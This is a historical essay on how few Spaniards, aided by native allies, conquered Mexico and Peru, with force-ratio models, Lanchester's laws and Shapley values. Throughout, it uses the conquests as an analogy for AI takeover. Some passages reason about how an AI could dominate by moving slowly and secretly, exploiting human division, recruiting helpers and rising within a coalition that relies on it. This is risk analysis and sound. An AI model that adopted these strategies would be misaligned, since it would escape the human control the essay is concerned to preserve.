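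The Andean evidence is thinner. The Inca empire was coming out of a civil war when Francisco Pizarro marched on its capital, Cuzco, in 1533. Manco Inca, a prince of the losing faction, offered to help drive out the army from Quito occupying the city. *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España* (Bravo Guerreira, 2003) collects similar offers from peoples the Incas had conquered, including the Cañari and the Chachapoya from the north of the empire. About fifty Cañari and Chachapoya joined Pizarro as he entered Cuzco, and a few years later 3,000 native warriors marched with one of his captains in the Chachapoya country.

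In 1536 Manco turned on the Spaniards and besieged them in Cuzco. Some accounts give the garrison 30,000 native allies. HistoryNet reports 196 Spaniards, some 500 Cañari and Chachapoya, and a handful of African and Morisco slaves. The figure of 30,000 includes other peoples and might cover the whole siege, but the numbers in Bravo Guerreira's sources make 500 easier to believe for the opening weeks.

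If the estimate of 500 allies is right, Cuzco is an awkward case for those who want to count everyone. Spanish chroniclers put Manco's army at 100,000 or more. With 30,000 allies, the garrison would have been outnumbered about 3 to 1. With 500, it would have been outnumbered nearly 140 to 1, almost as bad as the Spaniards-only odds at Tenochtitlan. The garrison had to hold a stone-built city until help came, which is far easier than conquering an empire, and captains elsewhere in Peru were on their way with allies of their own. But so few allies at Cuzco itself can't explain away the long odds there.

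Fighters were only part of what native lords supplied. The lords of Jauja, in the central highlands, recorded on knotted cords what they had given Pizarro and later Spanish captains. A recitation from 1554, which the Khipu Field Guide reproduces in *Khipu Recitation*, lists hundreds of measured items, including, near the top, 261 men carrying maize, potatoes and quinoa. If porters, guides and cooks belong in the count, every ratio in this debate understates the native share.

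Bones from Puruchuco, a burial site near Lima, offer a check that doesn't rely on testimony. Murphy, Gaither and colleagues (2010), in *Violence and weapon‐related trauma at Puruchuco‐Huaquerones, Peru*, examined the skeletons of 258 people over the age of 15 from two cemeteries in use between about 1470 and 1540. They found unhealed injuries from around the time of death in 48 people. The rate was 13 per cent in one cemetery and 25 per cent in the other, where the dead lay in shallow, hastily dug graves. The researchers suggest that these people died in Manco's uprising, which also reached Lima.

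Few of the wounds at the Inca cemetery came from European weapons. In *Inca cemetery holds brutal glimpses of Spanish violence*, Bower describes five people out of about thirty with injuries that may have. One skull has a probable gunshot wound, another has three small rectangular holes of the kind a steel spike makes, and three more skeletons have injuries that Spanish weapons probably caused. NOVA's *The Producer's Story* gives an earlier count of three clear cases among 70 skeletons. Maces, clubs and other Inca weapons probably caused many of the remaining injuries, and the team found no sword cuts.

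The injuries suggest that native allies of the Spaniards did most of the killing, which fits what the written sources imply about other battles, but the evidence isn't conclusive. A fractured skull can show that a club was used but not who swung it, and the researchers allow that Spaniards might have borrowed Inca weapons. Sword thrusts into soft tissue leave no trace on bone. In the other cemetery, every violent death came from an Inca weapon, and the researchers attribute these deaths to fighting between Inca communities at about the time the Spaniards arrived. The bones therefore make it unlikely that Spanish steel killed most of the people buried there, but they don't show how many of the killers were fighting for Spain.

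### Whether the Spaniards conquered Mexico

Kokotajlo encountered the revisionist argument when he started to read more history after his essay. He had written down a set of predictions before opening a nineteenth-century account of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, and a commenter told him the book was out of date and recommended Restall. The commenter denied that so few Europeans had conquered these places, and said that Cortés and Pizarro had used local allies to destroy two young and unpopular empires. The commenter added that for a long time afterwards the Spaniards had far less control than Germany had over occupied Poland or France, with no hold over most people's lives, and that calling these men conquerors meant accepting their own propaganda.

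Kokotajlo agreed with most of the particular claims but still called it a conquest. He replied that if the Spaniards didn't conquer the Aztecs, then Alexander didn't conquer Persia. His test was whether the losing side could still undo its defeat. If a society has no realistic chance of expelling the invaders after some date, they have conquered it by that date, even if the worst is still a century away. He was interested in how long people would have to react to a dangerous AI, and by this standard it hardly matters if an AI takes decades to reach into everyday life, so long as people have lost the means to remove it.

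This standard is sensible, fits the usual meaning of an AI takeover, and makes Restall's "incomplete domination" compatible with conquest. But it is hard to apply. In Mexico, the Tlaxcalans could have finished off the Spaniards who retreated to Tlaxcala in July 1520. By the end of 1521 the chance to overthrow them had probably passed, though nobody could have been sure at the time. In Peru, Manco came close to throwing the Spaniards out four years after they had seized the emperor, and they needed nearly forty years to control all the Inca lands. The Kaqchikel of Guatemala fought a guerrilla war until 1530. Kokotajlo himself saw another difficulty. If Spanish rule was not much worse than what came before, people may have left it in place because they lacked the desire to overthrow it, not the power.

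Counting everyone who fought shows that the allies also had a window of opportunity, which Kokotajlo's reply leaves out. It stayed open longer than the Mexica's and closed without a battle.

### A small party in a large coalition

Counting everyone who fought means that the conquest of Mexico no longer proves that a tiny force can beat a huge one. Anyone who wants to show that an AI could do so will have to find another example.

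The 1,000 Spaniards still ended up in charge, though, and a little algebra shows where the surprise has gone. With S Spaniards, A native allies and D defenders, as before,

S/D = S/(S + A) × (S + A)/D.

The left side is the ratio of Spaniards to defenders. The right side contains the Spaniards' share of their own coalition and the ratio of that coalition to the defenders. With 150,000 defenders again, the left side is 1 to 150. If the Spaniards had 24,000 allies, they were 4 per cent of the coalition, and the coalition faced odds of 1 to 6. If they had 200,000 allies, the coalition outnumbered the defenders by about 4 to 3, but the Spaniards were only half of one per cent of it. Counting more allies therefore makes the victory less remarkable, but it makes it more remarkable that so small a minority ended up dominant.

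Oudijk and Restall stress how much of the fighting native allies did, but they also call the Spaniards the initiators of the war and its ultimate beneficiaries. That second point may be the more disturbing one for anyone worried about AI, because a party can rise within a coalition without overpowering its partners all at once, as long as they keep preferring it to each other. An AI that several governments or companies relied on could be in that position without winning any fight by its own strength.

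The Spaniards in Mexico had two advantages that an AI might lack. More Spaniards kept arriving from overseas, and epidemics kept killing their Indigenous allies for the rest of the century. An AI with enough computers could make up for the lack of reinforcements by running more copies of itself, but it would have no obvious equivalent to the epidemics. The revised history therefore supports the claim that a small party can end up ruling a large coalition, but it doesn't show that this is likely or, given how long Spanish control stayed partial, that it happens fast.

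### Humanity as one side

Some writers on AI risk doubt that an AI would face eight billion people as a single opponent. They argue that a sensible AI would move slowly and secretly, giving people no single event to rally against. People would disagree about whether there was a threat, and some would obstruct countermeasures out of ideology or self-interest.

The conquest of Mexico offers a precedent for the second half of this argument. Carballo points out that in Mexico the myth of the heroic few goes along with a belief that the Tlaxcalans were traitors to their people. The charge makes sense only if they belonged to a single native people. Restall finds that the city-states of Mesoamerica had a great deal in common but that people were loyal only to their own state, an attitude he calls micropatriotism. Nobody in 1521 fought for "the natives" as a single group, because that grouping came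 from Spanish law and later histories.

An appeal to unity could fail even after everyone had seen what the invaders were like. When Manco rose in 1536, he called on all the Inca empire's former subjects to join him. Guamán, a Chachapoya lord, captured the envoy and executed all his prisoners, including the envoy, as a warning to the whole country. Guamán had recently been the Inca emperor's prisoner, and had less to fear from the Spaniards than from an Inca victory.

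If this is a fair model, an AI's force ratio should include human helpers on the AI's side and leave out people who don't fight. Karnofsky's lower figure of 200 million AI copies gives a ratio of 1 to 40 against all of humanity. If one person in ten actively resists and everyone else stays out, the ratio is 1 to 4, even with no human helpers. Most of humanity took no part in any given past war, and there's no obvious reason to count everyone as a combatant in this one.

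There are two counterarguments. First, the peoples of the Americas knew very little about each other's experience. Pizarro had consulted Cortés, but the Incas, as far as Kokotajlo could discover, did not know what had happened in Mexico. Governments today would hear within hours if an AI openly seized power in another country. Second, people who stay out of a conflict at the start can enter it later. The Kaqchikel helped Alvarado against the Tz'utujil and were fighting him by the end of that year.

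## The case for weighing what each group contributed

A headcount gives a mounted lancer the same weight as a man with a sling, whether it covers only the Spaniards or everyone who fought. It may therefore be the wrong measure for explaining why one side won. The explanation depends on what each group could do and whether any other group could have done it instead.

### Breaking the line and pouring through

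Armies in central Mexico fought in long lines. In *Xicotencatl*, an article on the Tlaxcalan general of that name, Ross Hassig explains that each side tried to break the other's line so that its men could get through the gap and attack the flanks. They seldom managed it, because both sides had the same weapons and tactics. According to HistoryNet, the larger army almost always won because it could stretch its line past the ends of the smaller one.

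In September 1519 the Spaniards' small cannon, matchlock guns, crossbows and mounted lancers opened gaps in the Tlaxcalan formations, even though the Tlaxcalans were winning the war between them. By the end of that war Cortés had about 250 men left, far too few to exploit such gaps, while the Tlaxcalans had many thousands. Hassig argues that the Tlaxcalan ruling council made peace partly because it recognised what a few Spaniards could do when joined to a large native army. That is partly conjecture, since the only first-hand accounts are Spanish, but the allies did combine forces this way later. According to HistoryNet, the Tlaxcalans dressed a few Spaniards as native warriors and hid them in the ranks until the Mexica had committed themselves to an attack.

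Neither the Spaniards nor the Tlaxcalans had done well without the other. Tlaxcala had been at war with the Mexica for nearly six decades, and HistoryNet estimates that it was perhaps twenty years from defeat. The Spaniards were nearly wiped out at Tlaxcala and again in June 1520, when Cortés had over 1,300 Spaniards but only 2,000 Tlaxcalans in Tenochtitlan. Weapons and Warfare reports that only a third of that force escaped.

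Even the Spaniards' capability edge depended partly on native help. A matchlock took about a minute and a half to load and fire, and a crossbow about a minute, while a native archer could shoot six times a minute. HistoryNet calculates that an hour of hard fighting with every weapon used 400 to 700 pounds of bolts, shot and powder. If half of the 200 native porters who marched inland in 1519 carried 50 pounds of ammunition each, the expedition had enough for seven to twelve hours. Under the direction of Martín López, a Spanish shipwright, Tlaxcalans also cut and shaped the timber for the warships that later controlled the lake.

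Daniel's *Tactical Factors in the Spanish Conquest of the Aztecs* gives the Spaniards more of the credit. Their infantry fought in close order and could hold its ground against Mexica units that left about six feet between men, while the cavalry rode through those units and scattered them. At Otumba, in July 1520, the survivors of the flight from Tenochtitlan beat a far larger Mexica army this way, with horsemen charging in groups of five. But Daniel describes infantry, cavalry and allies as parts of a single tactical whole, and notes that the Spaniards were easier to surround in the early battles, when they had few allies. Otumba suggests that a Spaniard was worth a great many warriors on open ground, but it doesn't show that the Spaniards alone could have taken an island city, where their horses had little room to charge.

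### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers and effectiveness might combine in battle. His linear law is meant for hand-to-hand fighting, in which each person can engage only one opponent at a time and the rest have to wait. Under this law, a side's strength is its numbers multiplied by its effectiveness, as in the crude model used so far.

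His square law is meant for aimed fire, when everyone on one side can shoot at anyone on the other. Suppose x fighters on one side each put a opponents out of action per hour, and y fighters on the other side each put b out of action. Then

dx/dt = −by and dy/dt = −ax.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that ax² − by² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, the side with y fighters runs out first. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger side fires more shots and also spreads incoming shots across more people.

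In *Lanchester combat models*, MacKay (2005) gives the example of an army that outnumbers its enemy two to one but whose soldiers are only a third as effective. Under the square law, the larger army wins by 4 to 3. But if the smaller army can split the larger one in half and fight the halves one after the other, the smaller army wins with nearly 60 per cent of its soldiers left.

Suppose 1,000 Spaniards face 80,000 warriors, the lowest estimate of the number of defenders, and each native ally is as effective as a defender. The table shows how many times as effective as a defender each Spaniard would need to be for the two sides to be equally strong.

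| How the Spaniards fight | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| Alone against all 80,000 | 80 | 6,400 |
| Alone, after 70,000 allies have attacked first and lost | 10 | 1,500 |
| Against 10,000 on one front, while 70,000 allies hold the other 70,000 | 10 | 100 |
| In the same line as 70,000 allies | 10 | about 20 |
| With 100,000 allies | none | none |

Only the number of allies matters under the linear law, but under the square law the same 71,000 people need a Spanish advantage of 20 to 1,500, depending on how they fight together. The figure of 20 comes from MacKay's rule for mixed forces, which multiplies average effectiveness by the square of the total number to get strength. It is so low because nearly all the defenders' blows fall on the allies, which leaves the Spaniards alive to use their advantage. Of the arrangements in the table, this one is closest to the tactics Hassig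 describes.

In Hassig's account, the Spaniards also made the Tlaxcalans more effective by opening gaps. Suppose a Spaniard fought no better than anyone else, but his presence improved the allies. With 70,000 allies, a 27 per cent improvement would be enough under the square law, and 13 per cent under the linear law. A modest improvement across a large army can therefore have the same effect as an enormous advantage held by a few soldiers.

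This works only if the allies are already nearly strong enough. With the 24,000 allies that Bernal Díaz counted, the Spaniards would have had to make each ally more than ten times as effective under the square law, or more than three times under the linear law. Similarly, if an AI advised one of two closely matched human factions, slightly better planning might be enough for that faction to win, but an AI whose only helpers were a small fringe group would have to make them far more effective.

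It is unclear which law fits Tenochtitlan. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to hand weapons and the square law to direct fire, but both sides used swords and missiles. Analysts sometimes compromise on an exponent of 1.5, which would put the edge for Spaniards fighting alone at about 720. MacKay also shows that when a few very effective fighters face a multitude, the outcome can follow the linear law at first even with aimed fire, because the few have plenty of targets while the many can't all attack them at once. The narrow causeways would have had a similar effect. If the 80,000 defenders had to attack in 80 successive groups of 1,000, the edge required under the square law would fall from 6,400 to 80. The square-law figure for Spaniards alone is therefore probably much too high.

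The laws have weaknesses that changing the exponent can't fix. They assume constant effectiveness, no reinforcements and a fight that continues until one side has nobody left. They leave out hunger, thirst, fear and allies who go home. MacKay reports that neither law fits the well-documented tank battle of Kursk or the Ardennes campaign very well, partly because real battles are collections of smaller engagements. Researchers who fitted the exponents to data found such different values for different battles that the method is little use for predicting the next one. The numbers in the table show how much the answer depends on assumptions that aren't visible in a headcount, and they shouldn't be read as estimates of how good the Spaniards were.

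Counting each Spaniard as, say, ten warriors corrects the headcount under the linear law, but it overvalues the Spaniards under the square law, because a man worth ten in attack is still one target rather than ten. Support troops also complicate simple totals. MacKay shows that if each fighter's effectiveness rises in proportion to the number of people supporting him, an army is strongest with half its members in support. By that reasoning the porters and cooks were worth counting too, though not as fighters. Many of the people who might help an AI would probably do similar support work.

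### Dividing the credit

Lanchester's laws estimate a coalition's strength but don't divide the credit for its victory among its members. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide it. He considered every order in which the members could join the coalition one at a time. In each order, a member gets credit for whatever it adds to what the earlier members could achieve. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders.

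In an example with three parties, the Spaniards, Tlaxcala and Texcoco, a victory is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. The parties can join a coalition in six orders. In each order, one party turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and which party does so depends on what victory requires.

| Order of joining | Spaniards plus either ally can win | All three are needed | Any two can win |
|---|---|---|---|
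| Spaniards, Tlaxcala, Texcoco | Tlaxcala | Texcoco | Tlaxcala |
| Spaniards, Texcoco, Tlaxcala | Texcoco | Tlaxcala | Texcoco |
| Tlaxcala, Spaniards, Texcoco | Spaniards | Texcoco | Spaniards |
| Tlaxcala, Texcoco, Spaniards | Spaniards | Spaniards | Texcoco |
| Texcoco, Spaniards, Tlaxcala | Spaniards | Tlaxcala | Spaniards |
| Texcoco, Tlaxcala, Spaniards | Spaniards | Spaniards | Tlaxcala |

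If the Spaniards are indispensable and the two allies can replace each other, the Spaniards get 2/3 of the credit and the allies 1/6 each. If victory takes all three, or if any two are enough, each party gets 1/3. These cases are illustrations, and nobody can rerun the war to find out which is closest. The first case fits if only the Spaniards could break lines while more than one native state could supply infantry. But Texcoco also provided a base beside the lake, and Tlaxcala had provided timber and a refuge, so perhaps neither could have replaced the other.

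The size of each group does not directly affect these shares. A thousand Spaniards who made up about one per cent of an army could deserve most of the credit for its victory if nobody else could do their job. If an indispensable party needs only one of n interchangeable helpers, its share is n/(n + 1). With ten possible helpers, it gets ten elevenths and each helper gets less than one per cent.

Competition among the newcomers, by contrast, reduces the credit each of them gets. If there had been two rival Spanish companies, either of which could have won with either native ally, each of the four parties would get 1/4 of the credit. Kokotajlo wondered why no local ruler played one group of Spaniards off against another, and this arithmetic shows what such a ruler might have gained. Similarly, an AI with unique abilities would deserve more of the credit than one of several comparable systems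 that a human faction could choose between.

The method doesn't settle whom to count, because someone still has to decide what a party is. Tlaxcala was a confederacy of four provinces, each with its own king. The provinces could evidently act separately, since Hassig describes how Xicotencatl had to stop attacking the Spaniards in 1519 when another province's commander withdrew his troops and an allied city's troops left too. If victory needed all three parties, each gets a 1/3 share. If we count the provinces individually, there are six parties with 1/6 each, so Tlaxcala's share doubles to 2/3 and the Spaniards' share halves, although nothing about the war has changed.

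Shapley's formula also treats every order of joining as equally likely, but the real order wasn't random. Texcoco's new leaders joined Cortés after seeing that Tlaxcala already had. Anyone who thinks the Spaniards recruited their allies through skill, as Kokotajlo does, might want to credit them with some of the allies' share. The formula can't settle that, because its inputs cover what each coalition could achieve but not how it formed.

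### Afghanistan in 2001

Military analysts had a similar argument about the 2001 war in Afghanistan, which is much better documented. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States set out to overthrow the Taliban government with air power, small teams of special forces and local allies, chiefly the Northern Alliance. According to HistoryNet, the Alliance had 15,000 fighters against 45,000 Taliban and several thousand foreigners. The bombing began on 7 October, and the Taliban lost Kandahar, their last major city, on 6 December.

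*Winning With Allies* (Andres, Wills and Griffith, 2005) says that about fifty American special forces soldiers achieved what planners had expected to require 50,000 American ground troops. Those soldiers faced roughly 50,000 enemies, a ratio of 1 to 1,000. A Hoover Institution (2018) background essay counts fewer than 200 special operators and intelligence officers, which would make the ratio about 1 to 250. With the Northern Alliance included, it is about 1 to 3. None of these ratios includes the aircraft, a serious omission because the aircraft supplied the firepower that the Northern Alliance had lacked.

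The Americans made the difference between stalemate and victory. The Northern Alliance had been fighting the Taliban for years without success. Biddle (2002) notes in *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* that the first significant delivery of weapons to Abdul Rashid Dostum, one of its generals, arrived only hours before his troops overran the Taliban defences at Bai Beche on 5 November. They won the key battle in the north with much the same training and equipment they had had before the Americans came, but now special forces teams were directing precise air strikes for them.

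Biddle argues that the skill of the local allies mattered, while some commentators concluded that almost any militia would do because the bombs did the real killing and the allies only had to occupy the ground. Well-hidden fighters of al-Qaeda, the Taliban's most committed foreign allies, survived heavy bombing in several places, and somebody had to attack them at close range. Biddle compares them to the soldiers in the trenches of 1916 who survived weeks of shelling. American firepower brought a decisive victory where the local allies were as skilled as their opponents, but attacks stalled where they weren't. At Tora Bora in December, many al-Qaeda fighters probably escaped because well-trained and motivated ground troops weren't sent in.

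This evidence is stronger than any from 1521 because Biddle could compare battles within a single campaign, where air support was similar but the ground troops differed. But it rests largely on 46 interviews with American participants, so the account of the allies comes mostly from their partners, as it does in Mexico. Still, Biddle's main conclusion doesn't especially flatter the Americans.

He also challenges the idea that the Taliban fell because Afghan commanders readily change sides. There were many defections, but most came after Bai Beche, when the Taliban were already losing the north. At Plassey, Mir Jafar's agreement with the British before the battle helped them win. Adding defectors to a force ratio without considering when they defected would make these two cases look alike.

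Andres and colleagues disagree with Biddle mostly about whether this could work elsewhere. Andres and colleagues think Afghanistan, and later Iraq, showed that military planners were too pessimistic about fighting through local allies. Biddle (2005) replies in *Allies, Airpower, and Modern Warfare* that in both countries the method worked only where the allies were about as skilled and motivated as the enemy. In Shapley's terms, the dispute is about how replaceable the allies are. The outsider deserves most of the credit if nearly any militia will do, but the allies deserve a much larger share if suitable ones are rare. In that case, an outsider who can't find them may be unable to win at all.

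An AI that supplied people with plans, intelligence or weapons would similarly depend on those people. The Afghan case suggests asking both how many of them there were and whether they could use what they were given. The parallel isn't exact, because an AI might also train its helpers or direct them minute by minute, whereas American special forces had no time for training once the battles began.

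### Counting troops against insurgents

Headcounts again looked attractive in the longer war that followed the invasion. Planners had once assumed that a government needed 10 or 15 soldiers for each insurgent. The 2006 US Army and Marine Corps manual, which the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) quotes, replaced that assumption with troop density, the number of security personnel per inhabitant. The usual benchmark was 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. Foreign soldiers, local soldiers and local police all count equally towards it.

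This counts everyone on one side and compares them with the population they have to protect and control. Comparing them with the population makes sense, because insurgents hide among it and recruit from it. But counting a foreign infantryman and a newly recruited policeman as equals ignores the differences in skill that Biddle found important.

According to the Hoover Institution essay, as many as 130,000 foreign and 300,000 Afghan troops failed to defeat an estimated 30,000 Taliban insurgents. That is a ratio of about 14 to 1, near the top of the old range. In a country of roughly 30 million people, it is also about 14 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, below the later benchmark. The old rule would have predicted a good chance of victory, while the later one would have indicated a shortage of troops. The failure doesn't prove the later rule right, since the quality of the Afghan forces, their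 pay and politics, and Taliban refuges in Pakistan could all have mattered more than troop density.

Numbers seem to matter to some extent. The studies covered in the Dupuy Institute's *How Many Troops Are Needed To Defeat An Insurgency?* used different methods, but each found a relationship between manpower and results. Jeffrey Friedman's 2011 study of 171 campaigns since the First World War also found that larger forces did better, but it found no support for a threshold of 20 per 1,000. Researchers disagree about how strong the relationship is, partly because some use the population of the whole country and others use only that of the area where the fighting took place. They also define success differently. Small Wars Journal reports that a revision of American doctrine dropped the 20 per 1,000 figure, and that by 2014 the manuals contained no force-level benchmarks.

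### Three questions that need different counts

Much of the disagreement about Tenochtitlan comes from using a single number to answer several questions.

To find out how strong a newcomer must be at the start, we should count only what it has before it recruits anyone. For Cortés, that means the 500 men of 1519. But this number is useful only with a description of the people he might recruit, because a small force needs much less of an advantage if it can join a side that is already close to winning.

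Explaining who won the battle requires counting everyone who took part and weighting them by what they could do and how well they worked together. An AI's side would include anyone whose work its plan depended on, whether or not they knew they were helping. Each person's weight would depend on how easily the AI could replace them.

A large contribution in battle also doesn't determine who rules afterwards. By 2002, as Andres and colleagues point out, Afghans largely governed Afghanistan, even though American air power had been essential to the Taliban's defeat. The Americans had wanted to leave most of the governing to Afghans. In Mexico the native allies had been just as essential, but the Spaniards ended up in charge. Hassig thinks the allies had brought the Spanish troops into their own older struggles and discovered too late that Cortés had other aims.

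A group's share of the credit can also change during a war. In September 1519 Cortés could not realistically have continued without Tlaxcala, and Tlaxcala had no other source of guns and horses. If we treat each as indispensable, each gets half the credit. By the spring of 1521 Texcoco had joined Cortés and the timber for his ships had arrived, which Hassig argues left him less dependent on the Tlaxcalans. If Texcoco could by then have replaced them, their share had fallen from a half to a sixth, even though they were sending more warriors than ever.

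## Why local allies fought for invaders and how loyal they were

Counting the native allies on Cortés's side assumes that they would stay, and whether that was a safe assumption depends on why they joined. If the Spaniards talked them into a war against their own interests, a persuasive enough newcomer might be able to raise an army almost anywhere. If the allies had their own reasons to fight, a newcomer would first have to find people with such reasons, and should expect them to leave when those reasons no longer hold.

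The historian Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), finds little evidence that anyone seriously believed the Spaniards were gods, although this is a popular explanation for why local allies fought for them. Cortés never wrote that anyone had taken him for a god, and his letters are the only surviving account that certainly dates from the conquest. Gómara was among the first to print the claim, in 1552, and the full legend of Cortés as the returning god Quetzalcoatl took shape only in the 1560s. People did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god", but the word also covered other powerful beings and people who impersonated deities in ceremonies. Townsend thinks people near the coast saw the newcomers as strange sorcerers who owed allegiance to nobody and might be useful against the Mexica.

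### Tribute on the coast

The Totonacs of the Gulf coast, Cortés's first allies, resented paying tribute to the Mexica, and Cortés used a trick to turn that grievance into an alliance. According to Díaz, Totonac lords complained that the Mexica demanded their children for sacrifice and labour, and that the tribute collectors carried off their wives and daughters. When five collectors arrived, Cortés persuaded the Totonacs to arrest them, then secretly freed two and sent them to Moctezuma with friendly messages. The Totonacs had now openly rebelled and needed Spanish protection, while Cortés was still on speaking terms with the emperor.

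Cortés allied with the Totonac lords, whose subjects were less enthusiastic. Hassig recounts that when Cortés destroyed the statues of the gods at Cempoala, the commoners revolted and had to be held back. Townsend writes that when Cortés marched inland, he took several coastal chiefs hostage so that nobody would kill the men he left at Veracruz or cut off their food.

### How Tlaxcala decided

Tlaxcala paid no tribute, but Mexica territory surrounded it. Cortés reported that its people ate no salt and wore no cotton because they couldn't go out to buy them. Tlaxcala also had few reliable allies. Its main ally, the city of Huejotzingo, had gone over to the Mexica in 1512 and returned only in 1517. Cholula, a day's march away, had changed sides a year or two before the Spaniards came.

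Two of Tlaxcala's four provinces, Ocotelolco and Tizatlan, held most of the power. Maxixcatl ruled Ocotelolco, which had the main market. Xicotencatl the Elder ruled Tizatlan, which controlled the army. He was blind and infirm, and his son, Xicotencatl the Younger, exercised most of his authority and commanded the troops. Hassig thinks nearly every major question before the rulers became a contest between Maxixcatl and the younger Xicotencatl. Once one of them took a position on the Spaniards, the other was almost bound to take the opposite one.

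The rulers first sent about 3,000 men to meet the Spaniards, who were travelling with Totonacs and so might have been working for the Mexica. The main force stayed hidden while a small party went ahead into the Spaniards' path. Hassig suggests this was a compromise between divided rulers, since it made the Spaniards show their intentions first. The Spaniards chased the party into an ambush, and the rulers then decided on war.

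Xicotencatl had nearly won that war when it stopped. Almost a fifth of the Spaniards were dead, most of the rest were wounded, and the men were close to mutiny. Cortés couldn't safely retreat, because he had promised to protect the Totonacs and they might have turned on him if he looked weak. But Tlaxcala was losing many warriors too, and its rulers began to think the Spaniards would be more useful as allies against the Mexica.

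Townsend puts more weight on threats. Cortés wrote that he had burned more than ten villages, one with over 3,000 houses, and that the Tlaxcalans preferred becoming vassals to seeing their homes destroyed. He had a motive to describe an alliance between equals as a surrender. Still, the burning probably happened, and it fits Hassig's account well enough, because each burned village strengthened Maxixcatl's case for peace.

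The council ordered Xicotencatl four times to stop fighting, and he refused each time. A victory would have raised his standing and his province's, while obeying would have made him look like a failed general. The council then told the army not to obey him. Chichimecatecuhtli, who led Maxixcatl's troops, was the first commander to withdraw. On Hassig's reading of Díaz, he may already have been fighting half-heartedly. Personal rivalry may therefore have saved Cortés from a defeat that his own men expected.

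Both rulers gave daughters in marriage to Spanish captains, so that each had a connection to the newcomers. In October 1519 the allies went to Cholula, where Cortés had the city's nobles killed in a courtyard. Spanish writers justified the massacre by saying that the Cholulans had planned an ambush with a hidden Mexica army. Hassig finds no evidence of such an army and doubts that it could have arrived in time. He also points out that Cholula wasn't on the way to Tenochtitlan. He suspects that the Tlaxcalans sent Cortés there to test his loyalty, since Cortés could hardly change sides after massacring the nobles of a Mexica ally. The massacre also restored the influence of Maxixcatl, whose family had relatives in Cholula.

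If Hassig is right, the Tlaxcalans did to Cortés at Cholula what he had done to the Totonacs over the tribute collectors. Hassig infers this from motives, but even without Cholula, his evidence makes it hard to see the Tlaxcalans as dupes. They tested the newcomers, argued over what to do and chose a policy that suited the dominant faction.

### What the allies expected

Kokotajlo asked why the Tlaxcalans didn't fear that the Spaniards would overthrow them next. Carballo's essay for Oxford University Press suggests that they had a different idea of what an overlord was. A dominant city-state in central Mexico, even Tenochtitlan, collected tribute and expected deference but didn't try to run its subjects' politics, religion or economy. Spain was building an empire that controlled all three. Someone who had known only the first kind of overlord could imagine that even the worst case, a Spanish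 victory followed by betrayal, would leave something like the existing order under a different overlord.

On this view the allies did consider the danger but underestimated it. They also had to compare it with a danger they knew. The Spanish might turn on Tlaxcala some years after taking Tenochtitlan, if at all, whereas the Mexica were already at its border. And a few hundred foreigners who depended on local people for food must have looked easier to get rid of than an empire.

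The last of these reasons is weaker if Townsend is right that the allies quickly grasped the importance of Spain's ships, because they would then have known that more Spaniards could come. But that knowledge could also have been a reason to join early, before the Spaniards had other local allies to choose from.

The Spaniards retreated to Tlaxcala in July 1520. In a passage from the American Historical Association's *Spaniards learn that the Tlaxcalans continue to support them*, Díaz recalls that the first town they reached gave them little food, and only in exchange for gold or green stones. The younger Xicotencatl urged Tlaxcala's rulers to abandon the Spaniards. The rulers continued the alliance but demanded more in return, including, Hassig reports, lordship over Huejotzingo, Cholula and Tepeyacac, and larger shares and rights in future. They evidently understood that Cortés was at his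 weakest and that this was the time to bargain.

The Tlaxcalans may not have understood that Cortés couldn't commit the Crown to anything, because he was still waiting for the king's approval. Even if he was honest, he might have been unable to keep his promises to them, since the people who would decide their future were in Spain and hadn't agreed to the bargain.

By 1521 the allies had more evidence of how the Spaniards behaved. Díaz has Mexica advisers warn their emperor that the Spaniards had enslaved many people from Tepeaca, Chalco and even Texcoco and branded their faces with hot irons. He can't have heard that speech and probably composed it himself, but he was willing to include the accusation. Chalco and Texcoco were on the Spanish side by then, and if their people knew about the branding, they kept fighting for Cortés anyway.

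### Leaving and returning

On 30 June 1521 the Mexica ambushed Cortés's men inside the city, captured dozens of Spaniards and sacrificed them within sight of the Spanish camps. Most of the allies then went home. By Díaz's count, those who stayed were a lord from Texcoco with about forty relatives and friends, a lord from Huejotzingo with about fifty men, and Chichimecatecuhtli and a few other Tlaxcalan nobles with about eighty. They came to roughly 170 men, less than one per cent of the 24,000 allies he lists at the start of the siege.

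The allies who stayed told Cortés that those who left had lost over 1,200 men. They also said the others believed a prophecy, which the Mexica were shouting across the lines, that all the Spaniards would soon be dead. Díaz says the allies came back after twelve or thirteen days, when the prophecy's deadline had passed. Texcoco sent 2,000 warriors, and large numbers followed from Tlaxcala and Huejotzingo, but few from Cholula.

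Cortés tells it differently. Townsend points out that in his letter, a messenger brings news of a ship at Veracruz, along with powder and crossbows from it, and in the next sentence the surrounding peoples come over to Cortés's side. She therefore suggests that the allies had practical reasons for returning. Cortés had also sent soldiers he could barely spare to defend Cuernavaca, an allied town, against friends of the Mexica, which would have reassured other allies that he could still protect them. The prophecy and the ship came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which brought the allies back. Both gave the allies evidence about who would win, which seems to be what they wanted to know.

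Hassig sees nothing unusual in this. Groups in Mesoamerican wars often gave or withdrew support depending on how the fighting was going, and one that backed the losing side might suffer politically but didn't expect to be punished for treason. Cortés told the returning warriors that Spanish law prescribed death for what they had done, but he needed them, and he forgave them on the grounds that they hadn't known the law.

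Most of these warriors, including those from the main allies, stayed at home instead of fighting for Tenochtitlan, even though the Mexica had sent pieces of dead Spaniards to towns around the lake as proof that they were winning. The warriors' departure almost emptied the attackers' side without adding much to the defenders'. If they had changed sides, the siege would probably have ended in those two weeks.

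### The execution of Xicotencatl

The younger Xicotencatl was the only prominent ally Cortés executed for desertion. In the usual account, he brought an army from Tlaxcala to Texcoco in the spring of 1521 and slipped off home that night, either to see a woman or to seize power. Chichimecatecuhtli noticed and told Cortés, who sent men to bring Xicotencatl back and hang him. Colonial writers called him a traitor, but after independence Mexicans made him a hero for resisting Spain.

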